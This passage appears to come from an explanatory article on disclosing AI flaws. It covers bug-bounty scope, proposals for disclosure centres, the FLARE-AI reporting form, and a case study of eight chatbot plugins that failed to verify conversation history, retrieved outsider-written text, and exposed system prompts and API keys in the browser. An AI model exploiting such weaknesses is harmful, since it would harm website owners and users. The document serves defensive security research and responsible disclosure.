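The dangerous dose would count as either harmful output or a false statement, both of which companies usually exclude. Piao and colleagues also found that most publicly recorded incidents concern what a model says, while companies and academic researchers concentrate on technical weaknesses. The reporting channels are therefore least open to the failures that the public most often encounters. The study did not cover companies that only install a chatbot on their website. A pharmacy chain would be in that group, and its most suitable channel may be a customer-complaints address.

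Proposals from 2025 aimed to have AI flaws reported and handled more like ordinary software flaws. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) called for standard report templates, agreed rules of engagement for testers, safe harbors, and disclosure centres that would pass each report to everyone affected. A disclosure centre would be especially useful for a messaging bot, because an outsider often cannot tell who is affected.

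FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts every kind of flaw and has only six required fields. Testers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing or sending such material can be a crime, so the system directs testers who report it to the proper authorities. For other flaws, it produces a standard report that the tester can keep or send to several recipients at once.

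During trials, security researchers complained that the form did not let them answer "unknown", and its developers changed it. A tester who has only seen the pharmacy's WhatsApp replies can now leave the model unidentified instead of guessing. But the system's recipients are AI developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinating bodies. The pharmacy and its bot-building service are probably not among them, although either may be at fault. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers, and they have not yet measured whether the system gets more flaws fixed.

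For now, the pharmacy is usually the best place to report a problem first. It knows who its suppliers are, and it can switch the assistant off while the suppliers look for the cause. The report should include the exact messages and replies, the times, the language, how many attempts the tester made and how many failed. It should keep the tester's theory about the model separate from these observations, so that a wrong guess does not discredit the rest.

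### What happened after disclosure

In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told the developers of all eight affected plugins that their plugins did not check the conversation history. Reporting was easy in this case because the researchers had installed the plugins themselves and knew which layer was at fault. Four developers replied within three days.

By December the developer of the most widely used plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers and introduced stricter system prompts. The second most widely used plugin remained vulnerable. Its developer explained that some customers' workflows depend on altering messages, and added only a warning in the log. The developers of the other six plugins had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared in November 2025.

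Only one of the eight plugins was fixed, but that fix covered more than half of the affected websites. In April 2025, traces of the eight plugins appeared on about 13,300 sites, and roughly 7,600 of them (about 57%) used the repaired plugin. The other 5,700 or so used plugins that were still vulnerable. Some of those sites would not have had a working chatbot.

The researchers' other reports had mixed results.

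| Flaw | Result |
|---|---|
| Bots retrieve text written by outsiders | The developers of the two most widely used plugins took no action |
| The system prompt is readable in the visitor's browser | One developer fixed it promptly |
| The website owner's key to the model provider is readable in the browser | The developer fixed it only partly, even after a second notice |

The last result is surprising because a leaked key lets a stranger run up charges on the owner's account. Some of the differences may come from how much work each fix takes. Hiding a system prompt is a small change, whereas separating customers' reviews from a shop's own text requires rebuilding the way the plugin collects data.

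The researchers published 13 months after their first report, while most of the plugins were still vulnerable. They referred to the plugins by number, which made the paper less useful to attackers but also kept website owners from looking up whether their own plugin was safe. Waiting longer would have protected the remaining sites only for as long as nobody else found the flaw. It had gone unnoticed for nearly two years, even though security researchers had found more than ten other flaws in each of the two most popular WordPress plugins in the study. But anyone who inspected a plugin's traffic could have found the flaw, and developers who had ignored a private report for a year had given little sign that they would act on another.
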